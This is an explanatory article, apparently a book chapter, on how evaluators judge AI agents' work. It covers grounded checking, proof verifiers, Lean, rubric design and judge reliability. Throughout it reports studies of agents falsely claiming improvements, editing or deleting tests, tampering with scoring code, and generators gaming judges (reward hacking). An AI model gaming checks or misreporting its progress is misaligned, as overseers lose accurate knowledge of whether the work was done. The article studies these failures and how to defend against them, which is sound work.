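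The first evaluator relied on the agent's account and accepted any real edit that came with a reason. The second, a stronger model than the agent, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up count. It was prompted to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could bloat the page and reduce sign-ups. The third read the simulator's sign-up count and accepted only changes that increased it. The counts of accepted changes below are calculated from the published rates, and the sign-up figures are averages over three runs that started from 33.3.

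| Grounding | Changes without benefit accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's account | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Summary and files | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. An evaluator that relied on those claims accepted everything. In one run with that evaluator, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three cycles as the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91.

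The stronger model did better, but four of the nine changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits, citing the clean design, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites, citing possible broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. Overall, it accepted 63% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

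The evaluator in the last row has a perfect record by definition, because it accepted a change only when the measure of success went up. A boundary task is more informative. Success there meant meeting five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The files contained everything needed to judge success, and the same model made no mistakes. It rejected the agent's continued polishing after the app met all five. In an earlier version of the test, which cut off part of the model's input, 17% of the changes it accepted brought no benefit. The evaluator that trusted the agent's account still accepted useless changes half the time.

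Reading the simulator might also have helped by giving the agent figures to learn from. To test this, Park and Choi ran a variant that returned only the verdict. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0 in this variant and 113.0 when the agent also saw the figures. The individual runs overlapped widely (104 to 122 with only the verdict, 92 to 130 with the figures), so most of the benefit probably came from rejecting harmful changes.

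Park and Choi call the experiment a pilot. It used one agent, one judging model, one open-ended task and the boundary task. The size of the effect depends on the simulator's weights, and a simulator that rewarded testimonials would have produced different numbers. Their draft plan had defined a false acceptance as accepting a change with exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three evaluators would have had zero false acceptances, because every bad change they accepted on the main task did harm. Park and Choi disclosed the new definition, which seems more sensible.

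A more basic objection is that the model had to predict how simulated visitors would react, which it couldn't learn from the files. Park and Choi answer that real marketing has the same problem, since by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail in controlled trials. That is a fair reply, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that, for some goals, measurement is more accurate than even a careful reader's prediction. The experiment tried only one model, so it doesn't show that better models can't predict more accurately.

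Real measurements are also harder to use than the simulator's. Sign-ups vary from day to day and may take weeks to reflect a change, so a rule that accepts every measured increase would sometimes accept noise and reject real improvements. Sign-ups may also be the wrong measure to optimize. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by 7, but the judging model rejected the change on the grounds that the added users would be unverified. The experiment counts this as a mistaken rejection, but many businesses would reject the change too.

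### Evaluators that check with tools

Evaluators with tools can collect evidence themselves. An early example is CRITIC, a 2023 method by Zhibin Gou and colleagues, in which a model checked its answers by searching the web or running code and then revised them. Current evaluators can use a whole computer.

The difference between reading an artifact and using it is clearest for software. The text-based judge in *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, receives code files and a rubric and must cite specific files or lines when it finds a failure, but it never runs the code. *WebGameBench* (2026) tests browser games by having an agent play them, for up to two hours per evaluation. The agent's instructions allow it to use the source code to explain a failure, but not as proof that a feature works. A judge that only reads the code might see a correct-looking function for the jump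 button and miss that another page element covers the button.

For documents and office work, the evaluator can open the result. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator that inspects the agent's workspace through a command line, a browser and the graphical interface. When the task is to export a PDF, it checks that the file exists, then opens it and compares its contents with the source. The evaluator has to link each judgment to its evidence and state any remaining uncertainty. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, a separate judge for each task checks the answer and its cited sources against a tree of small criteria, then combines the results into a score.

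Some of the evidence an evaluator needs disappears once the agent starts work. The evaluator in *Verify by Doing* (2026) reads the saved state of business applications and, when possible, compares it with a snapshot from before the run. If the payment system contains a refund for the customer, the snapshot shows whether the agent issued it or it was already there. The evaluator's prompt also includes the warning that "a successful read is not proof of task success". For example, the evaluator may find a refund record with the wrong amount.

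Most of these systems score agents for benchmarks or select training examples, so they don't measure how much a loop would gain. An evaluator with tools costs more to run than one that only reads, and it can do damage. It may place a real order while testing the checkout in a live shop, for example, so it should work on a copy or have read-only access.

Someone also has to write the checks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents partly by querying Google Workspace for the structure and formatting of the documents they produce. The first version of each script always contained mistakes or missed steps, so people corrected it against a reference answer they had made by hand. An agent can write the checks instead, but in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), between 35% and 75% of the evaluation programs from the baseline methods scored outputs by looking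 for keywords. Such a program would accept the support email if it contained the word "refund", even in a sentence refusing one. Specialised instructions reduced the share to 20%.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Deterministic checks can miss errors. For the stack program from the first section, a test might add 3, 1 and 2 and check that the smallest item is returned as 1. A function that always returns 1 would pass. HumanEval's original tests also let through many of GPT-4o's wrong programs.

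Tests can also reject good work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier collection of open mathematics problems, each with a custom checking program. In July 2026 the collection's maintainers removed two problems because their programs wouldn't reliably recognise a correct solution.

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them more easily, by deleting a failing test or changing the expected answer. If it can only read them, it can still write code that handles just the tested cases. In their review of related work, Park and Choi describe SpecBench (2026), which compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. The gap grew steeply with task length. They also describe RewardHackingAgents (2026), a benchmark in which agents that build machine-learning models can tamper with the code that computes their score or let test data leak into training. One defence is to lock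 the evaluation code.

A model that reads the artifact can help detect this kind of cheating, which is often visible in the code. In EvilGenie (2025), another benchmark in the same review, an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting it, and hidden tests added little. That fits the boundary task, where a model did well once it had the evidence. Judges did worse at detecting false claims of success. Advani (2026) tried five judges with five prompts on runs where the agent had confidently reported completing a task it had failed, and no combination was reliable.

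A team whose loop depends on tests should probably keep them where the agent can't change them, hold some back, and have a model read the code for special cases. Park and Choi's field example suggests watching the outcome as well. A consumer web service ran an agent for six weeks and let the agent judge its progress from its own analysis. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and traffic stayed flat or at zero. This is a single case without a control group, but checking the sign-up log would have revealed the problem.

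### Proofs in ordinary language

In mathematics, by contrast, a proof contains most of the evidence an evaluator needs, though the evaluator may have to look up results the proof cites. If access to evidence were the only difficulty, a capable model that read the whole proof should judge it well.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Aletheia's verifier accepts a correct solution as the final output, sends one with minor faults to a reviser, and returns a critically flawed one to the generator for a new attempt. If the verifier approves nothing within a set number of attempts, Aletheia reports failure.

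The Aletheia team separated checking from writing because this helped the model notice flaws it had missed while writing the solution. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong answer look well supported. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 95.1% overall and 98.3% on the 29 it answered. With the same base model, it also outscored Deep Think, its underlying reasoning system, at similar and larger amounts of computation. This is better evidence for a loop than a comparison with a single attempt that uses little computation, although the team couldn't control Aletheia's computation precisely. On doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right.

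Aletheia's verifier looked much weaker on open problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as unsolved. Aletheia returned 212 solutions that its verifier had approved. Of the 200 that human graders could classify, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

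A verifier with a fair catch rate can produce that result when nearly every draft is bad. If the 488 problems without an approved solution all had bad solutions that the verifier caught, its catch rate for the whole run would be 488 out of 625, or 78%. The rate would be lower if some of the rejected solutions were right. The loop also gave wrong solutions several chances to pass. It still served its purpose by reducing the number of problems the experts had to read from 700 to 212.

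Newer versions did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions from February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions, and both answered the same six questions and no others. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one of the two solutions correct. But each version submitted at least one flawed solution. On question 7, an extra checking call had marked one version's answer as fixable and revised it. Experts still found a critical flaw, because the proof used a rule about infinite spaces without the conditions that make it valid.

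The other version's answer to question 7 was correct, but *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a different verifier, an agent that checks individual steps, failed to validate it in three runs. The agent often stalled on conventions that specialists leave unstated. At one point it marked a step as wrong because a paper it had found online wrote the same series in another form, though it later withdrew the objection. Checking a proof therefore requires some knowledge of what its author takes for granted, as well as the text itself.

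Web access has similar limits. Without it, Aletheia's model invented papers to cite. With search and training in how to use it, the model mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain. To catch this error, an evaluator has to open the paper and look for the cited result.

### Training a verifier and checking its complaints

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier instead of relying on prompts. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier listed the faults in each proof and gave it a score. If the output was in the right format, the reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score.

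Under this reward, a verifier could give a bad proof the right score, invent the faults, and still receive the full reward. In a loop, the generator would then revise the proof to fix problems that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. Because the meta-verifier produced those ratings, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than reporting faults more accurately.

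Before special training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct when it wrote and assessed them in one response, even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for both the quality of the proof (weighted 0.76) and an honest assessment of it (0.24), so admitting an error earned a higher reward than falsely claiming success.

For the hardest problems, the program started with 64 proofs and had the final model analyse each one 64 times. For up to 16 rounds, it revised the best proofs using analyses that reported faults, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

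Requiring a proof to pass all 64 analyses is stricter than the majority votes in Iyengar's experiments, where extra verdicts barely helped on maths problems. Suppose each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw. A majority vote would almost certainly accept the flawed proof, but the chance that at least one of 64 analyses finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. However, if each analysis has a 1% chance of reporting a fault in a good proof, that proof will pass all 64 only 53% of the time. Real analyses tend to miss the same flaws, so repetition will catch less than this calculation suggests.

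*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. *QED* (2026) keeps the prover and the verifier in separate contexts to prevent circular reasoning. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With so small a sample, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The experts' agreement also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

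### What a formal proof checker adds

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, the most widely used system in this work, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the stated theorem, as *Eureka* (2026) explains. The kernel catches effectively 100% of bad proofs of the theorem as written in Lean, even ones that might persuade a human or a model.

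With an evaluator this reliable, the rest of the loop can be simple. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent, solved nine open Erdős problems with Lean. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop that alternated between generating a proof and checking it solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest. Checking also took little of the running time in Eureka's own public proving service, where Lean accounted for 9% and the model for 86%. The service proved 670 of 672 university competition problems in one benchmark.

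A proof written in ordinary language can also be checked formally afterward. Aletheia's own verifier and human experts had already accepted its solution to Erdős problem 1051. *LeanMarathon* (2026) then used agents to translate a paper extending that result into Lean, and the checker accepted all 8,513 lines. This doesn't yet work in many areas of modern mathematics, because Lean's library lacks the definitions needed to state their theorems.

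The checker doesn't verify that the Lean theorem means what the mathematician meant. An agent that changes an assumption or a definition may make the theorem much easier, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it. The effect is the same as weakening a test. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translation into Lean fails on 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all of the system's translations were valid Lean, but only 57% to 62% were faithful to the original. For full proofs, the system reduces this risk by having a model compare the main theorem with the source text before work on the proof begins, and then locks the wording. Checking the statement separately is much shorter than checking the whole proof, but it is still a model's judgment of an artifact.

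Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the statements of 50 recent theorems into Lean by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then ran three audits in which they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to test special cases and look for suspiciously easy proofs. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In 7 others, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem allowed a polynomial with no variables, for which it is false. The team checked each finding by hand and corrected the statements before releasing them in August 2026. By early October, nobody had found another mistranslation.

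## Turning a standard into criteria an evaluator can apply

Most people who ask for work have only a rough standard in mind, such as "the data looks good", rather than one as exact as a theorem stated in Lean. The evaluator has to apply that standard to drafts the person has never seen. If the wording leaves gaps, the evaluator may fill them differently in each round and give the generator conflicting instructions.

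### From "the data looks good" to a rubric

In its manual for outcomes, Anthropic recommends replacing "The data looks good" with criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". An evaluator can check for a numeric price column, but a file with wrong prices would also pass. The developer usually needs several criteria to cover everything the vague sentence meant.

Suppose an agent collects laptop prices from 12 online shops, and a manager wants data that looks good. A developer can start by asking her what would make her send a file back. She might mention prices that her spreadsheet can't add up, missing shops, wrong prices, and used laptops mixed in with new ones. The developer then turns each complaint into a criterion that names something observable and sets a threshold.

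| Complaint | Criterion | What can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices don't add up | Every row has a shop, a model, a link and a numeric price | Ordinary code |
| Missing shops | All 12 shops appear, each with at least 20 laptops | Ordinary code |
| Wrong prices | In a random sample of 20 rows, at least 19 prices match the linked page | A model with a browser |
| Used laptops | No row in the sample links to a used laptop | A model with a browser |

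Code can check half of this rubric, but it can check less when standards are more subjective. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model try to match four simple programs, which looked for defects such as repeated phrases and cut-off endings, to 75 criteria for summaries, medical answers and chat replies. The model found no matches.

The thresholds have error rates of their own. If the manager accepts 5% wrong prices, a file with exactly that error rate will still fail the 19-out-of-20 rule 26% of the time. A file with 20% wrong prices will pass 7% of the time. A larger sample would distinguish the two files more reliably, but the evaluator would have to open more pages.

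Weights matter if the program adds up the scores. An agent that always gets the format right but often includes used laptops would get three quarters of the marks for a file the manager can't use. The developer can give more weight to whatever the generator does badly, or require a minimum score on every criterion, so that good formatting can't make up for bad data.

Scored examples help with borderline cases, such as whether a laptop sold as "open box" counts as used. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such examples when GPT-4o grades student essays. It reports agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders rank the essays identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Adding three scored essays and some context raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders on word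 choice from 0.452 to 0.554. On a test of instruction following, where the examples came from other tasks, agreement hardly changed (0.464 to 0.471).

Anthropic also suggests giving Claude a known good piece of work, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into a rubric. A person should then edit the rubric, because a single example may have features that don't matter. The manual's sample rubric for a company valuation spreadsheet requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". An evaluator can check whether they are stated, but "reasonable" is as vague as "looks good". Another criterion in the rubric is much easier to apply because it caps long-term growth at the growth rate of the economy.

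### Comparing the evaluator's verdicts with a person's

The last step is to have a person and the evaluator judge the same few dozen drafts, then compare their verdicts on each criterion. In a March 2026 post on long-running agents, an Anthropic engineer describes doing this for an agent that tested software. At first the agent found real problems but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed the prompt. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, though the agent still missed some bugs.

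Reading the explanations can also expose a badly worded criterion. Han and Kim tested a criterion that required an answer to ask the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting of questions failed, but then marked the criterion as met. It's safer to word every criterion so that "yes" means the draft is good.

Han and Kim's main experiment is evidence against replacing the person with several models. Five current models scored the same texts, and an editing model rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the five rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts went from 0.501 to 0.494. When a criterion has two possible readings, the rewrite can make every model adopt the same one even if the experts meant the other. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between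 models to find unclear criteria, and human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

Average error is not enough to compare an evaluator with human ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a second model revised a judge that rated software on a five-point scale. The revision left the judge with nothing to grade against, so it returned prose without ratings. The measured error still fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, because every output now counted as a 3, which was closer to the human average than the judge's original 4s and 5s. Separate catch and false alarm rates for each criterion would have exposed the failure.

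### Anthropic's frontend design experiment

In the same March post, the engineer describes trying to get more distinctive web pages out of Claude, which tended to produce safe, predictable layouts. The engineer wrote four criteria: design quality (whether the page feels like a coherent whole), originality, craft (spacing, typography and contrast) and functionality. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality. The criteria also penalized typical signs of AI-generated design, such as purple gradients over white cards.

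Both the generator and the evaluator received the criteria. The evaluator also got examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to the engineer's and reduced drift between rounds. The evaluator used the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then chose whether to refine the design or try a different one. Each run had 5 to 15 iterations and took up to four hours.

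Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the pages grew more complicated. Later versions tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run. For a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished dark landing page. The tenth replaced it with a 3D room where visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

The wording of the criteria affected the pages' style as well as their quality. When the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the pages started to look alike. Even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Part of the improvement therefore needed no second call, as with the fuller first prompt in the Self-Refine experiment.

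The post doesn't isolate what the evaluator added. One person wrote the criteria, calibrated the evaluator and judged the results, and didn't compare them with an equal number of independent pages made from the same criteria.

### How reliably models apply a rubric

How often models agree with people depends heavily on the criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models and human experts compared research plans. They agreed 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear.

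The grading scale also affects how often models and people agree. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports this agreement as macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible verdict equal weight. Agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 with pass or fail to 0.53–0.57 with a third option for partial credit. Some drop is normal because a third option adds ways to disagree, but a loop usually needs only a pass or fail on each criterion anyway.

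An evaluator can be too lenient or too strict about partly met criteria, and a team can't assume which until it has measured it. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a model's scores matched those of three psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. In the most common disagreement, the model gave full credit where the psychologists gave half. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were stricter than the experts. They caught 89% to 98% of the violations that people found, but also rejected items that people accepted.

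Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that LLMs marked essays by learners of English much lower than human graders did. The human graders gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 36.3% of cases, while none of three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did so in more than 4.2%. A loop using one of these models with a pass mark of 4 would have rejected nearly every good essay. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, scored examples might fix much of the problem, but they didn't test this.

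People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any evaluator can do. In *FinTrace* (2026), which covers financial tasks, a judge's agreement with the human consensus on final-answer quality was 0.720, while people's agreement with one another was 0.567. A consensus is easier to match than any one person's judgments because it averages out individual quirks.

An evaluator can give the same output different scores on repeated runs. Han and Kim had models score summaries from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of repeated runs. The scores differed in 24.6% of pairs for GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, 8.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 2.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature zero. Judges may also agree less as the work improves. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges graded reports by three research systems, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.654 on the weakest system's reports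 and 0.398 on the best system's. An evaluator in a loop may therefore be least reliable in the last rounds, when it has to decide whether to stop.

Position bias affects evaluators that compare two answers. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers about an image, then choose again with the order swapped. It picked the same answer both times in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 86% on another. When the judge revised its own instructions after each inconsistent case, consistency rose to about 94% on both, at 3.9 times the cost. Scoring one draft at a time avoids the problem, but a program that picks the best draft by comparing pairs should judge each pair in both orders.

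Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, a bias that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. A rubric can make this worse, since most criteria reward a draft for including something and few for leaving something out. A word limit enforced by ordinary code, like the 150 words for the support email, is a simple safeguard.

### One call per criterion, or one for all

An evaluator can judge the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. The argument for separate calls is that, within a single call, the score for one criterion can influence the scores that follow. For example, a judge that gives an essay's ideas a low score may also mark down its grammar.

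With older models, judging each criterion in a separate call sometimes made a large difference. On instruction following, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a single call for all the criteria. The single call led it to answer "yes" too often. Separate calls usually did better on essays too, but by much less. On instruction following, one overall score agreed with people better (0.536) than either method, perhaps because counting the criteria a response meets gives trivial and essential ones equal weight.

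Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the comparison with newer models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks. Of 27 comparisons between one call and separate calls, 16 showed accuracy within five points, two clearly favoured one call, two clearly favoured separate calls, and seven were inconclusive. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost rose much less, mainly because a judge writes something about every criterion either way.

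| Judge | Cost of separate calls relative to one call | Verdicts that differ between the methods | Verdicts that change when one call is repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.8 times | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.8 times | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 times | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Ordinary variation between runs could account for more than half of the apparent effect of switching methods. With a recent model, one call for all the criteria is a sensible default, and it may help the evaluator notice when two of its requests conflict. Separate calls make sense when the criteria need different evidence, such as a price list for one and a browser for another.

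The same study tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A decision model can't give a generator feedback on what to fix, but it could decide whether a draft needs a critique. A decision model adds little as a second opinion. When Jev, one of the two, was confidently wrong on graded scales, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

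### When the generator learns to please the evaluator

If the evaluator's score doesn't accurately measure what the user wants, a loop can raise the score without improving the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require intent to deceive, since a program that keeps whatever scores well will also keep outputs that the evaluator mistakenly scored too high.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed this with 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge, revising each essay five times and judging it with a rubric for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. Each model did this under four settings, producing 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people from a team of 23 graded each version with the same rubric, without knowing which round it came from.

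With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Conventions was the only criterion on which both the human and judge scores kept improving. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one revision or declined in later ones. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but human scores were rising again by the end.

A separate copy of the judge, given one essay at a time without the conversation, stayed close to the human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge received different numbers of earlier rounds. A fresh context may therefore protect against this kind of inflation, at least for these two old models, though the study didn't test different models in the two roles.

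Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a newer test on code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight solutions each, and the program kept the two highest-scoring solutions from each round as examples for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the solutions through a popular evaluation tool, used as the tool's documentation recommends. Hidden tests measured whether the code was correct.

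One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. Opus found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, let through only 4 such solutions out of 96. On two easier tasks, the generator's solutions were correct from the start, so there were no faulty ones for the judge to let through.

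A rubric can be flawed even if the evaluator applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to satisfy a rubric beat the original model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared answers without it. A model can gain points by covering every item in the rubric while its answers become less precise, relevant or concise. Numerical measures can have the same problem. In an early study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimized code. The measured score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of the optimizations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

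Quality can fall during revision even when the generator isn't exploiting the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite copied tables from images and revised each copy seven times using a judge's feedback. On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 41.6% of the tables getting worse and 23.9% improving. On 272 tables from other documents, the average hardly changed. In a smaller comparison, accuracy fell just as much when the generator received only a general request to improve. Rewriting a whole table let the model damage parts that were already right, and the judge mostly failed to detect the damage.

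### What the remedies achieved

Gozel tested a defence in which the judge solves the task before seeing any candidate, then accepts only candidates that match its own answer. In earlier work by Zhou, which Gozel describes, this defence cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%. Telling the judge to reason step by step while it could see the candidate left that share at 71.9%. Gozel examined 24 relevant default configurations in evaluation software and found that none uses the defence and nine use the step-by-step instruction.

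On the interval task, the defence reduced the number of highly scored wrong programs to zero in both runs. On a task about reading durations, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's own answer was wrong. In one run, the generator's programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's solution.

A cheap test can help predict this. Gozel asked each judge to solve every task three times and ran the answers through the hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence with Opus and 3 pence with Haiku. Neither judge ever solved the duration task. Haiku solved the interval task every time but Opus solved it only once, so the defence's perfect record with Opus on that task may be partly luck. The method also needs a task with one right answer, or at least one right behaviour, which rules out most writing and design.

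Hiding part of the rubric makes it harder for a model to optimize for the exact criteria. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout removes a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. A deployed loop could withhold a few criteria from the generator for a final check, but the generator can't deliberately meet a requirement it hasn't been given. Hidden criteria should therefore test the stated requirements in new ways, as Gozel's hidden tests did.

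A held-out judge, which never gives the generator feedback, can show when hacking begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may just mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap is a warning sign. A team could grade a few dozen loop runs the same way and set the maximum number of rounds just before the scores diverge. Both judges will miss anything the rubric leaves out, so the held-out judge should also compare some drafts without the rubric.

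Another remedy is to make the judge quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that an answer could earn credit just for including a claim that it was correct. At one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score didn't distinguish between them. The revised judge had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met and give no credit for such claims alone.

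Running fewer rounds helps, but it may not be enough. In Kim's financial tables, 44% of the total loss came with the first revision, so stopping there would have avoided only a little over half of it. Telling the generator to preserve the table's structure made severe losses less common but didn't improve accuracy, and it didn't reliably prevent those losses when the judge's feedback stayed in the prompt. Choosing the version the judge scored highest didn't fix the loop either, because the judge often gave different versions the same score, and the first draft was still the better choice for these tables.

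### Creative work

People can agree on some requirements for creative work, but others depend on taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) reports that evaluators agreed more about whether a design followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. Evaluators could identify unreadable text or a broken layout, but personal preference mattered more once a design was competent. A rubric can describe one person's taste, as the frontend criteria did, but a high score then means only that this person would probably like the result.

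Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, tested whether repeated rounds help with recipes for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. They adapted FunSearch, a method originally used to solve mathematical problems. A model writes many candidates, a scorer ranks them, and the best become examples in later prompts. The candidates receive no written critique, so the method tests selection rather than revision. Afterwards, four models rated each run's best recipe from 1 to 5 for fluency (richness of ideas), flexibility, originality and elaboration.

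More rounds made little difference to creativity. Runs with 5, 15 and 30 iterations averaged 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93, compared with 3.64 for 30 human entries. The loop was optimizing a score from a contest-style rubric for the recipe and its accompanying story. In a separate comparison with a single iteration, repeated search raised that score from 4.00 to 4.71, but creativity ratings stayed at about 4.1.

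Changing the scorer mattered more. Recipes selected by a smaller Meta model, with 8 billion parameters, got higher ratings for overall creativity, fluency, flexibility and elaboration than those selected by a 17-billion-parameter model, though originality didn't differ. Raising the generator's temperature brought no significant gain, while lowering it reduced originality. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the larger scorer may have been less sensitive to the variety that the final judges rewarded, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better evaluator of creative work.

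These results reflect only model preferences, because no person rated the generated recipes. The larger scorer was also one of the four final judges. That should have favoured the recipes it selected, but they still got lower ratings. The judges didn't rank the contest's real winner first, though they gave it a higher mark for originality than the generated recipes. One recipe from a 30-iteration run tops crescent rolls with yuzu and tomato sauce, prosciutto, and whipped cream mixed with matcha and parmesan. A model can recognise that the combination is unusual, but someone has to cook it to find out whether it tastes good.

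## Screening what comes in

An input guardrail checks the user's request instead of a draft. It might stop a student using a company's support chatbot to do maths homework, or a person who wants help making a weapon. The check has to work from the request alone, often while the user waits.

### From the request to the response

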